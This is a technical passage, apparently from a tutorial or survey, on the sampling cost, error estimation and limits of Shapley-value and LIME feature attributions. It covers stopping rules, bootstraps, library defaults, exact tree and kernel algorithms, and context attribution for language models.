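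ProxySPEX is the best choice at very small budgets. According to Witter and colleagues, it beats KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature, or 500 for a 100-word text. Its boosted trees have built-in limits on how closely they follow the data, which helps when there are hardly more masks than features. KernelSHAP is more accurate than ProxySPEX at moderate budgets. RegressionMSR does worse than KernelSHAP at very small budgets, presumably because a correction estimated from a few dozen masks is mostly noise.

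OddSHAP has an advantage only when the budget is large enough to fit a useful number of interactions. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of its fitted tree model, including that model's bias.

At large budgets, the regression itself becomes slow, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of terms. With 60 features, a full third-order polynomial takes about 360,000 times as much work per mask as a linear surrogate. OddSHAP limits the number of terms to a tenth of the budget, so doubling the budget doubles both the masks and the terms, and the regression takes eight times as long. Above 10,000 masks, the regression accounts for nearly all of the method's own running time. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions at that point instead of letting it grow with the budget.

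## Estimating the error and deciding when to stop

The benchmarks in earlier sections compared estimates with exact Shapley values or with the results of very large samples. Someone explaining a single loan decision has neither, but they can use the masks they have already evaluated to estimate how much the attributions vary by chance. They can then put an error bar on each attribution and forecast how many more masks they need to shrink it to a given size.

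### An error bar from batches

The most direct way to measure sampling error is to compute an explanation several times with different seeds and see how much the attributions differ. Covert and Lee build this into a single run of KernelSHAP. While the masks accumulate, they also fit a separate regression to each batch of $m_0$ masks and calculate how much each attribution varies between batches. The final estimate uses all $m$ masks, and variance falls as $1/m$, so

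$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \approx \frac{m_0}{m}\,\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{batch}}\bigr).$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. In the loan example, income's attribution has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between batches of 100 masks. A run of 1,000 masks contains 10 batches, so the standard error is $1.9/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.6 points, and the interval is 35 ± 1.2.

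The batches reuse masks that KernelSHAP already evaluates, so computing the error bar requires more regressions but no more model evaluations. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter with ten batches and about a tenth with fifty.

### The stopping rule and the forecast

Covert and Lee suggest stopping once the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions:

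$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

Comparing the error with the gap makes the rule independent of the units of the model's output. Because the standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation per sample, the same rule also gives a forecast of the number of samples:

$$m_{\text{needed}} = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

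Suppose the largest standard deviation per sample is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. The square of their ratio is 1.5625, and dividing it by the square of the tolerance gives the required number of samples. A tolerance of 0.01 requires 15,625 samples and leaves a standard error of 0.004, while a tolerance of 0.05 requires only 625 and leaves a standard error of 0.02. The gap affects the number of samples as much as the tolerance does. If the gap were 0.04 with the same standard deviation, a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 1.6 million samples.

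Covert and Lee checked the forecast on a census income prediction with a tolerance of 0.005. It was too high on average at first, but became more accurate as samples accumulated. Early forecasts are imprecise because they square the standard deviation, which roughly doubles its relative error. A forecast from ten batches is typically off by almost half. Checking the stopping rule after every batch also makes sampling likely to stop when the estimated error happens to be too low, so it makes sense to require a minimum number of batches.

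### Intervals from a single fit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, get intervals from one regression, without batches. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the surrogate's misses as random noise:

$$v(z) = \sum_i \phi_i z_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

The larger a mask's weight $\pi(z)$, the smaller the expected miss. The methods combine this with a prior, an assumption made about the coefficients and $\sigma^2$ before any evaluations, to get a posterior, a probability distribution for each coefficient given the evaluations. The posterior mean is the weighted ridge solution that LIME already computes, so the attributions stay the same. The posterior's spread gives a 95% credible interval, which should contain the coefficient with 95% probability.

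Slack and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of masks. If masks keep each feature with probability 1/2, an interval of $\pm h$ takes a total of

$$m = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2}$$

masks, where $s^2$ is the average weighted squared miss in an initial sample and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. The 4 appears because a mask's zeros and ones have a variance of 1/4. In the loan example, LIME's surrogate misses by 7.5 points on every mask. With equal weights, $s^2$ is 56.25, and an interval of ±1 point takes 864 masks. The standard error of $15/\sqrt m$ for the same surrogate gives the same number.

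Slack and colleagues call $h$ the width of the interval, but their derivation sets it equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width. A user who enters 0.1 expecting that total width would therefore get 0.2, and would need about four times as many masks to halve it.

The noise assumption is false, because the misses follow a fixed pattern set by the model, so the intervals need testing. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 masks and counted how often they contained the coefficients that 10,000 masks gave:

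| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven digits | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's intervals were about as reliable as intended, but BayesSHAP's were often too narrow. On COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants were arrested again, BayesSHAP's intervals missed 12% of the values instead of 5%. These results used a very weak prior. When Slack and colleagues gave BayesLIME a strong prior that the explanation's errors in fitting the model were tiny, the share of values its intervals contained fell to 72% for one digit.

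The required number of masks varied widely between inputs. For images of the digit 4, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 5,000 masks at the loosest precision tested, and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Any fixed number of masks would be wasteful for some of these images and far too small for others.

### Error bars without repeated subsets

The methods so far assume that masks are drawn independently, but several of the better versions of KernelSHAP avoid repeating a subset. For the loan example, Covert and Lee's formula predicts that reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 3,060 masks, although evaluating each of the eight subsets once gives the exact answer.

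The ordinary bootstrap has the same flaw. It draws $m$ masks with replacement from the $m$ already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted coefficients is the estimated error. If the original sample contains every subset, the true error is zero, but the resamples still omit some masks and repeat others, so the estimated error is positive.

Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, introduces a "symmetric bootstrap" that avoids this. Suppose the sample contains $n$ of the $N$ subsets of a given size. In each resample,

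$$\tfrac12\,n\left(1-\frac nN\right)$$

randomly chosen subsets count twice, the same number drop out, and the rest count once. With 20 of 40 subsets, five count twice, five drop out and ten count once. With all 40, every resample is identical and the estimated error is zero. When the formula gives a fraction, the method alternates between the two nearest whole numbers.

Aanes tested the bootstrap on life-expectancy data by comparing its error estimates with the actual variation over 300 fresh samples. With 16 features and 400 sampled subsets, the estimates were close to the actual variation. The doubled half bootstrap, an older method of the same kind, did equally well. The built-in bootstrap in shapr, an R package for conditional Shapley values, underestimated the error for most features.

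With five features and only 14 sampled subsets, the symmetric bootstrap's largest error estimates were a little too small. The doubled half bootstrap did poorly, and about 50 of its 300 resamples didn't determine a unique solution, compared with 16 for the symmetric bootstrap. Both tests used one data set and explained a linear model, so the method still needs testing on models with strong interactions.

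### Stable values and stable rankings

Attributions can be accurate enough for any practical purpose while their order still changes between runs. In the worked case above, 15,625 samples reduce the largest standard error to 0.004. If two features both have that error, their errors are independent, and their true attributions differ by 0.004, they would appear in the wrong order in 24% of runs. Reducing that to 2.5% would take about 120,000 samples.

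In general, if two attributions differ by $\delta$ and the estimated difference has a standard deviation of $\tau$ per sample, the order is wrong in fewer than 2.5% of runs once

$$m > \left(\frac{1.96\,\tau}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Income leads savings by 10 points in the loan example, and KernelSHAP needs only about 52 masks to rank them this reliably. If the lead were 1 point with the same scatter, it would need about 5,200. No number of masks can reliably rank two features that are exactly tied.

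Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, build a test of this kind into LIME's feature selection. As Lasso's penalty relaxes, the next feature to enter is the one most strongly correlated with the surrogate's current misses. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be these correlations for the two leading candidates. Each is an average over the samples, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their individual terms. S-LIME accepts the leading candidate only if

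$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{m}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% level. The factor of 2 is there because the test is about whether a second run would make the same choice, and both runs have sampling error. If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the sample to $m(z_\alpha/z)^2$, where $z$ is the lead divided by the square root in the formula, and starts the selection again. With a lead of 0.02, $\tau = 0.5$ and 1,000 samples, $z$ is 0.89, so the next attempt uses about 3,400 samples.

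To show why such a test is needed, Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast-cancer data with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and even their order varied.

They then ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each, with up to 10,000 samples allowed for S-LIME. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of runs, on the same scale as GLIME's test, where 1 means identical lists.

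| Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

All 20 LIME runs had the same top two features, so an overlap of 0.61 for first place means that one feature led in 15 runs and the other in 5. S-LIME settled that order, but it didn't fully settle fifth place, where two features had nearly the same effect. Without a cap on samples, a tie would keep the method running forever.

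Stability required more samples for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs. Across 50 predictions, S-LIME raised the average overlap of the top five features from 0.34 to 0.99, but Zhou and colleagues had to let the sample grow to as many as 100,000. S-LIME also tests only the two leading candidates at each step. With five steps at a 5% significance level, the chance that a second run would differ in at least one step can reach about 23%.

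The order in which Lasso selects features can vary between runs even when their coefficients can be recovered exactly. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random points per run from the noiseless function $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$. In about 20% of runs, Lasso selected the third feature before the second. An ordinary regression on the same points would have returned the exact coefficients every time. The order varies because Lasso chooses features by correlation, which depends on the sample, before it has fitted all the coefficients.

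If the user doesn't need a strict order, presenting a near-tie as a tie takes less computation than resolving it. In an example from Slack and colleagues, 100 masks left BayesLIME's intervals for a COMPAS prediction overlapping so much that the most important feature was unclear. With 2,000 masks, the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

### Choosing the next mask

Uncertainty estimates can also guide the choice of masks. BayesLIME's "focused sampling" generates a pool of candidate masks and favours those for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. The variance of the prediction for a mask $z$ is proportional to $1 + z^{\top}Vz$, where $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients.

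Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on photographs of French bulldogs. It came within a fixed distance of a 10,000-mask reference explanation after about 300 evaluations, while random sampling needed at least 450. They also report larger gains on BayesLIME's measure of uncertainty, but distance to the reference is the better test because it doesn't rely on the noise assumption.

A distant mask can have a very uncertain output and still hardly affect the fit, because its weight is close to zero. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, take the weight into account. Their method, EAGLE, selects the masks with the largest expected information gain about the coefficients, which for this surrogate is

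$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz\bigr).$$

On six data sets, EAGLE needed 310–390 evaluations to concentrate the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This comparison favours EAGLE, since it measures the quantity EAGLE is designed to improve. Repeated runs also agreed more closely. On census income data, the average overlap of the top five features was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for LIME. Some of that agreement could come from EAGLE choosing similar masks in every run, which would not make the explanation more accurate.

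The selection also takes time. With 500 masks on COMPAS, an explanation took 8.16 seconds with EAGLE, 14.56 with BayesLIME and 0.113 with plain LIME. LIME could have evaluated roughly 35,000 more random masks in the time that EAGLE spent choosing 500. Suppose random sampling needs $r$ times as many evaluations as an adaptive method for the same accuracy. Adaptive selection then saves time only if

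$$\frac{\text{extra time per mask}}{\text{time per evaluation}} < r-1.$$

If it halves the number of evaluations, for example, choosing a mask must take less time than evaluating one.

With a linear surrogate, there is also little to adapt to. The matrix $V$ depends on which masks the method has evaluated but not on the outputs, so the method can't learn from them which features interact. ShaplEIG, which Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ShaplEIG*, uses a Gaussian process instead. This is a flexible surrogate that predicts the output for a new mask from the outputs for similar masks and also estimates its own uncertainty. It works as follows:

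1. Evaluate $d+1$ masks drawn by leverage sampling.
2. Fit the Gaussian process. It learns from the outputs how much each feature matters when judging whether two masks are similar.
3. For each candidate mask, calculate how much its evaluation would reduce the joint uncertainty about all the Shapley values.
4. Evaluate the best candidate and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 has an exact formula because Shapley values are weighted sums of the outputs. Rundel and colleagues also found a way to calculate it without listing all $2^d$ subsets. The outputs affect the choice of masks only through step 2. If removing age hardly changes the outputs, two masks that differ only in age count as nearly identical, so there is little reason to evaluate both. Fixed sampling distributions give all subsets of the same size the same probability, so Rundel and colleagues expect the largest gains when a few features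 cause most of the interactions.

In tests on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and at most 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG had the best overall accuracy. Other methods beat it only over short ranges of budgets and by small margins, and RegressionMSR was the only established method that sometimes came close. Both ShaplEIG's surrogate and its choice of masks contributed to its accuracy. Leverage sampling with the same Gaussian process was consistently less accurate, except in the first 100 or so steps on the largest problems. Evaluating the mask with the most uncertain output often did worse than random sampling, because an uncertain output may have little influence on the Shapley values.

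Refitting the Gaussian process took up to about 2 minutes per step with up to 16 features, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. Rundel and colleagues therefore refitted it only occasionally on the larger problems. Nine of the 15 problems concerned the performance of a learning algorithm. One evaluation in such problems can mean retraining a model, which can make the overhead worthwhile. Paid access to a large model can also make evaluations expensive enough to justify the overhead.

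Choosing masks with ShaplEIG is rarely worth the time for an ordinary image classifier. With 16 patches and 10 milliseconds per evaluation, running the classifier on all 65,536 subsets takes about 11 minutes and gives the exact Shapley values. ShaplEIG takes 2 minutes per step, so it would choose only five or six masks in that time.

### What the intervals leave out

These intervals estimate how far a result is from the answer the same method would give with unlimited masks, so they don't include errors in that answer. In the homeownership example, one random background gave income 22 points instead of 25. With enough masks, the interval would shrink around 22 and exclude the correct value of 25. Drawing new background rows for every batch would include this error in the variation between batches. Aanes's bootstrap has a similar problem with conditional value functions, because it treats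 the estimates of $v(S)$ as fixed.

Comparing batches can't reveal a bias that they all share. The one-split tree from the previous section gives savings a value of zero in every batch, so the error bar for that value is also zero, although the correct value is 25.

For LIME, the interval narrows around a value that depends on the kernel width. In the loan example, that value could be 35 or 47 points for income. BayesLIME can warn of a poor fit because it estimates the surrogate's error separately from the uncertainty in the coefficients. With more masks, the interval around 35 shrinks towards zero, but the estimated error stays at about 7.5 points.

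## What an explanation costs

A stopping rule gives the number of masks that an explanation needs, but not the time it takes to evaluate them. With marginal replacement, each mask requires one model evaluation for every background row, and each prediction requires its own set of masks. If $P$ is the number of predictions to explain, $c$ the cost of one model evaluation and $r$ the cost of fitting the surrogate, the total cost is

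$$P\,(m\,B\,c + r).$$

Methods that use a single replacement for each mask, such as LIME, have $B = 1$.

The regression is usually a small part of the computation. Fitting a linear surrogate with 30 features and 2,108 masks takes about 1.9 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. A classifier returns scores for all classes in one run, so explaining ten classes takes ten regressions but no more model evaluations than explaining one.

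### What the libraries run by default

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP's automatic setting uses $2d + 2{,}048$ masks for a model with $d$ features, or 2,108 masks for 30 features. It evaluates the model on each mask once per row of background data, which the user supplies, so 100 rows require 210,800 evaluations to explain one prediction. LIME evaluates the model once on each of 5,000 altered rows.

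Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME's 5,000 evaluations took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees. That is at most 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation, the rate behind the last column of this table:

| Method, with 30 features | Masks | Rows per mask | Evaluations per prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, SHAP library | 2,108 | 100 | 210,800 | 2 minutes |
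| Permutation sampling, SHAP library | 620 | 100 | 62,000 | 37 seconds |
| LIME | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 3 seconds |
| Permutation sampling, Captum | 750 | 1 | 750 | 0.5 seconds |
| KernelSHAP or LIME, Captum | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.02 seconds |
| Every subset | 1.07 billion | 100 | 107 billion | 2 years |

For tables with up to 11 features, KernelSHAP's budget exceeds the number of feature subsets, so it is enough for an exact calculation. For tables with too many features to enumerate, the SHAP library uses permutation sampling by default instead of KernelSHAP, according to the guide to its *Permutation explainer*. The standard setting is ten cycles, each of which goes through a random feature order forwards and backwards and takes $2(d+1)$ masks.

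Captum's explanations take little compute because they use few masks and only one replacement value per feature, which is zero unless the user chooses another. The documented default for Captum's *KernelShap* is 50 masks, but the function uses 25, and Captum's version of LIME has the same discrepancy. Captum's examples use 200 masks for 16 features.

Captum also offers an exact calculation that goes through every feature order. It takes $d \cdot d!$ evaluations, or 4,320 for six features. According to Captum's documentation, $2^d$ evaluations would be enough, which is 64 for six features, one for each subset.

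Other implementations have sample budgets closer to those of the original libraries. RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries for graphics processors, sets KernelSHAP's budget with the same formula as SHAP. The manual for the R version of LIME lists 5,000 samples for tables and text and 1,000 for images. The R package *kernelshap* evaluates every subset of features when there are eight or fewer and uses 200 background rows by default, so eight features require 51,200 evaluations.

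One of SHAP's defaults causes an error that taking more samples can't fix. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features unless the user changes a setting. Suppose each of 30 features adds 2 points to a score, for a total of 60. The attributions of the ten remaining features must still sum to 60, so each gets 6 points instead of 2. Changing the setting to "num_features(30)" keeps all 30 features.

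Researchers also use small sampling budgets. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 200 samples per explanation on 32 data sets, the largest of which had 1,776 features. They shifted each input slightly 20 times and measured how much the explanation changed. Across groups of models with similar accuracy, the average change was 0.89 to 1.46 for KernelSHAP and 0.02 to 0.64 for feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time and draws no random masks. Some of the change in KernelSHAP's explanations therefore probably came from new masks rather than from the shifted inputs.

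### What a smaller error costs

Halving the standard error that comes from the choice of masks takes four times as many masks. In the example with 30 features, that means 8,432 masks and 843,200 evaluations. Halving the error from the background sample too takes 400 rows instead of 100, which brings the total to 16 times the original number of evaluations, or about 3.4 million. If each mask gets its own fresh background row, four times as many evaluations are enough to halve both errors, because the number of rows grows with the number of masks.

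With a fixed background and a fixed number of evaluations, the best split between masks and background rows is the one where both contribute equal error. Suppose $m$ masks contribute a variance of $900/m$ and $B$ rows contribute $625/B$. With 2,108 masks and 100 rows, the standard error is 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the background. Using 550 masks and 383 rows takes about the same number of evaluations and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

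For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference input or summarising the background by cluster centres. A single reference cuts the evaluations in the example from 210,800 to 2,108. But either choice changes the value function, and cluster centres can change it a great deal.

### Time per evaluation

The same number of evaluations can take seconds or hours, depending on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image classifier. If they also used 5,000 samples for Inception, each evaluation took about 0.12 seconds, 200 times as long as for the random forest.

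Explanations now take less time. Lindl and colleagues' LIME explanations of images took 4.4 seconds each in 2026, though with different networks and hardware and possibly a different number of samples. KernelSHAP's 210,800 evaluations would take about 48 seconds at the speed Chugh and colleagues measured for LIME on COMPAS.

Batching, or running the model on many altered inputs in one call, reduces the average time per evaluation because each call has a fixed overhead. If a call takes 5 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per input, 2,000 altered inputs take 10.2 seconds one at a time and 0.3 seconds in batches of 100. Captum sends one altered input per call unless the user raises the limit. It can also split a batch across several devices. Batching and splitting shorten the wait but don't change the number of evaluations, so a user who pays per evaluation still pays the same amount.

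Caching, or storing outputs for reuse, saves evaluations only when the same altered input recurs. With a fixed background, the empty subset has the same value for every prediction, so the program needs to compute it only once. SHAP's permutation method also skips background rows that already have the explained input's value for the feature it is adding or removing. If a table has 30 yes/no columns and the background rows match the applicant in 80% of cases, only about a fifth of the 62,000 evaluations remain.

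### Exact algorithms for known structures

Even at 48 seconds each, explaining 10,000 predictions would take more than five days. For some kinds of models, an algorithm that uses the model's structure can compute exact Shapley values in far less time.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees and ensembles of them. A tree's output is the value of the leaf that the input reaches, so the tree is a sum of simple functions, one for each leaf. Shapley values are additive, so the algorithm can compute them for each leaf's function separately and add up the results.

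With a single replacement row, each leaf sets conditions on the mask. Some features must be kept, because only the explained input's value leads to that leaf. Others must be removed, because only the replacement value does. Suppose a leaf has the value $u$ and requires $a$ features to be kept and $b$ to be removed. Its contribution to the Shapley value of each feature is

$$u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ if it must be kept,} \qquad -u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ if it must be removed.}$$

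The loan model has four leaves when written as a tree. The score is 70 with income and savings, 30 with income only, 20 with savings only and 10 with neither. The fraction is 1/2 for every leaf, so income gets $(70 + 30 - 20 - 10)/2 = 35$ and savings get $(70 - 30 + 20 - 10)/2 = 25$.

With 1,000 trees of 32 leaves each and 100 background rows, this calculation involves 3.2 million leaf-row pairs, however many features there are. Enumerating the subsets of 30 features would require running all 1,000 trees 107 billion times.

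Another version of TreeSHAP uses no background rows. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) cites an algorithm of this type, Linear TreeSHAP, whose number of steps per tree grows with the number of leaves times the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 160,000 steps. Neither version has mask-sampling error, but they use different value functions and can give different attributions.

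Mohammadi and colleagues developed an exact method for another family of models, which includes many support vector machines. These models compare an input with each of $n$ training points, and each similarity score is a product of one factor per feature. The method removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, and it reuses intermediate results across features. The computation for all $d$ attributions grows with $d^2n$.

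With $d = 30$ features and $n = 10{,}000$ training points, the new method takes about $d^2n$ steps, or 9 million. One ordinary prediction takes about $dn$ steps, or 300,000, so KernelSHAP's 210,800 evaluations would take about 63 billion. In a timing test, brute force could handle at most 20 features in 20 seconds, while the new method scaled to 1,000.

The method is this fast partly because its removal rule needs no background data. The rule sets the removed feature's kernel factor to 1. With the common Gaussian kernel, a factor of 1 means that two values are identical, so removing a feature has the same effect as assuming that the input matches every training point on that feature. No real applicant can match all of them at once. The attributions are exact for this rule, but they can differ from those of marginal replacement.

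### Networks that predict attributions

When the model's structure offers no shortcut, a second network can learn to produce the explanations. Musco and Witter point out that users often want to explain many inputs, and that information from one input can reduce the evaluations needed for the next. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network that takes an input $x$ and returns all its attributions $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ at once. The network's parameters $\theta$ minimise KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over many inputs and subsets:

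$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Training samples subsets with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP and requires the attributions for each input to sum to the usual total. For a single input, the loss is lowest at the Shapley values, by the same theorem that KernelSHAP relies on, so training doesn't need finished explanations as examples.

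Another approach is to run a sampling method on many inputs, with few samples for each, and train the network on the noisy estimates. Random errors largely cancel out across inputs, but a bias in the estimates would carry over to the network.

Once trained, the network explains a prediction in one run. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many predictions the user needs to explain. Suppose training takes 20 million evaluations. KernelSHAP would reach that total after about 95 predictions at 210,800 evaluations each, or after about 9,500 predictions if it uses a single reference input and 2,108 evaluations each. If the user retrains the explained model, they may have to train the network again.

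The network's errors are also harder to detect, because repeated runs always give the same answer. Drawing more masks reduces KernelSHAP's error for a particular applicant, but the network draws no masks for that applicant, so its error can't be reduced this way. Comparing the network's explanations of a few dozen predictions with KernelSHAP's, computed using many masks, gives an estimate of the network's typical error. That estimate is less reliable for applicants who are unlike those in the training data.

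### Language models

For a language model, one evaluation is a full pass through a very large network. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies how to explain an answer with few passes. The method attributes the answer to sentences in the prompt's documents. It deletes random sets of sentences and calculates the probability $p$ that the model would still give its original answer. This takes one pass for each set of deletions, whereas generating a new answer would take one pass per token (word piece).

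ContextCite's surrogate predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than the probability, because a linear function can go above 1 or below 0. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 masks were enough for the surrogate to closely match the model. Ordinary regression would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so ContextCite uses Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero.

Lasso works here because most answers depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts.

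If the 98 sentences contain 5,000 tokens, the model processes about 80,000 tokens of context for 32 masks that each keep about half the sentences. Deleting one sentence at a time takes 98 passes and 485,000 tokens. KernelSHAP's default of 2,244 masks would take 5.6 million tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured how much the answer's probability fell after they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 passes, ContextCite generally outperformed deleting one sentence at a time, as well as scores based on the model's attention weights or gradients. It improved further with 64 to 256 passes.

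Deleting one sentence at a time is by definition the best way to find the single most influential sentence. But it can miss a fact stated in two sentences, as in the "1 OR 1" example.

ContextCite's small budget is riskier when an answer depends on a combination of sentences. *TracLLM* (2025) gives the example of a model that concludes Alice is taller than Charlie from two sentences, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both, and a random mask keeps both only a quarter of the time. If an answer needs five sentences, one mask in 32 keeps them all, so 36% of runs with 32 masks would never include all five together.

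Using larger parts reduces the number of features. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) divides the context into about 10 passages and averages over 50 random orders, which takes up to 500 evaluations. Many of these orders share subsets, so caching the results would reduce this to about 300 evaluations. Evaluating all 1,024 subsets, roughly three times as many, would give exact values. When the features are single words, ProxySPEX needs about 2,000 evaluations for an input with 100 features.

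*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three earlier ways to reduce the computation needed for one-at-a-time deletion. One is to use a proxy model for the attribution. Another is to work in stages, such as deleting whole paragraphs first and then single sentences within the important ones. With ten paragraphs of about ten sentences each, two of which matter, this takes about 30 passes instead of 98.

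The third is to store the model's intermediate results for the text before the deleted sentence, since the deletion doesn't change them. This saves about half the work on average when only one sentence is deleted. It hardly helps ContextCite, because a random mask keeps on average only one sentence before the first deleted one.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model for the attribution. Exact Shapley values take much less computation for such a model, so the method can score individual tokens. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, so how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

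## What exact attributions can still get wrong

Even exact Shapley values, such as TreeSHAP's, can mislead a user, because very different models can share them.

### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose a second bank's model starts at 10 and adds 35 points for income and 25 for savings, with no interaction. Its Shapley values are 35 for income, 25 for savings and 0 for age, the same as for the original loan model.

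| Features kept | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| income | 30 | 45 |
| savings | 20 | 35 |
| income, savings | 70 | 70 |

If both banks lend at scores of 40 or more, the first bank rejects an applicant who can show only an income and the second approves the same applicant, which nobody could predict from the attributions.

With three features, $v$ has eight values, and the explanation summarizes them in four numbers, including the starting level. With 20 features, it summarizes 1,048,576 values in 21 numbers. Reporting an interaction for every pair of features would distinguish the two loan models, but it would add 190 numbers to a 20-feature explanation.

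### Small changes to the input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to small changes. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency condition, with the average prediction over the background data as the starting level. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages a network's gradients along a path from a reference input. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

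A model with income as its only feature shows the problem. An applicant earns 50,000 and scores 60. Half of the background applicants earn 30,000, half earn 70,000, and all score 40. By completeness, income's attribution is 60 − 40 = +20. This calculation doesn't use the scores at 49,000 or 51,000, so a small raise could increase or decrease the applicant's score. If the background applicants scored 80 instead, the attribution would be −20, even if the model's scores near 50,000 stayed the same.

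Now suppose a user must decide from the attributions alone whether a small raise would increase the score. Let $a$ be the user's lowest chance of being right among all models where it would, and $b$ the lowest chance among models where it would reduce the score. The theorem implies that

$$a + b \le 1.$$

No rule based on attributions has a better worst case than guessing. A coin toss is right half the time whether or not the correct answer is "increase", so its accuracies in the two cases sum to 1. Always answering "increase" gives the same sum, because it is always right when that is the correct answer and always wrong otherwise.

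The theorem requires two assumptions. Some background data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is usually true. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the behaviour being asked about inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions can reveal the weights.

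Bilodeau and colleagues also studied very simple functions, $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They put the probability that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at 25–50%. That range holds when the background values average zero. For $n = 2$, the probability is 30% if the background has a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.6, but 2% if every background value is 0.8.

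The paper also reports experiments on trained networks, which might behave better than the worst case. For each of eight data sets, the researchers trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of each example, with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding features with a large local effect. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

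The result about raising a feature partly reflects the test's rule that a positive attribution means a higher value would raise the output. That rule would often fail even for a linear model, where a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative SHAP attribution whenever its value is below average. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the attributions.

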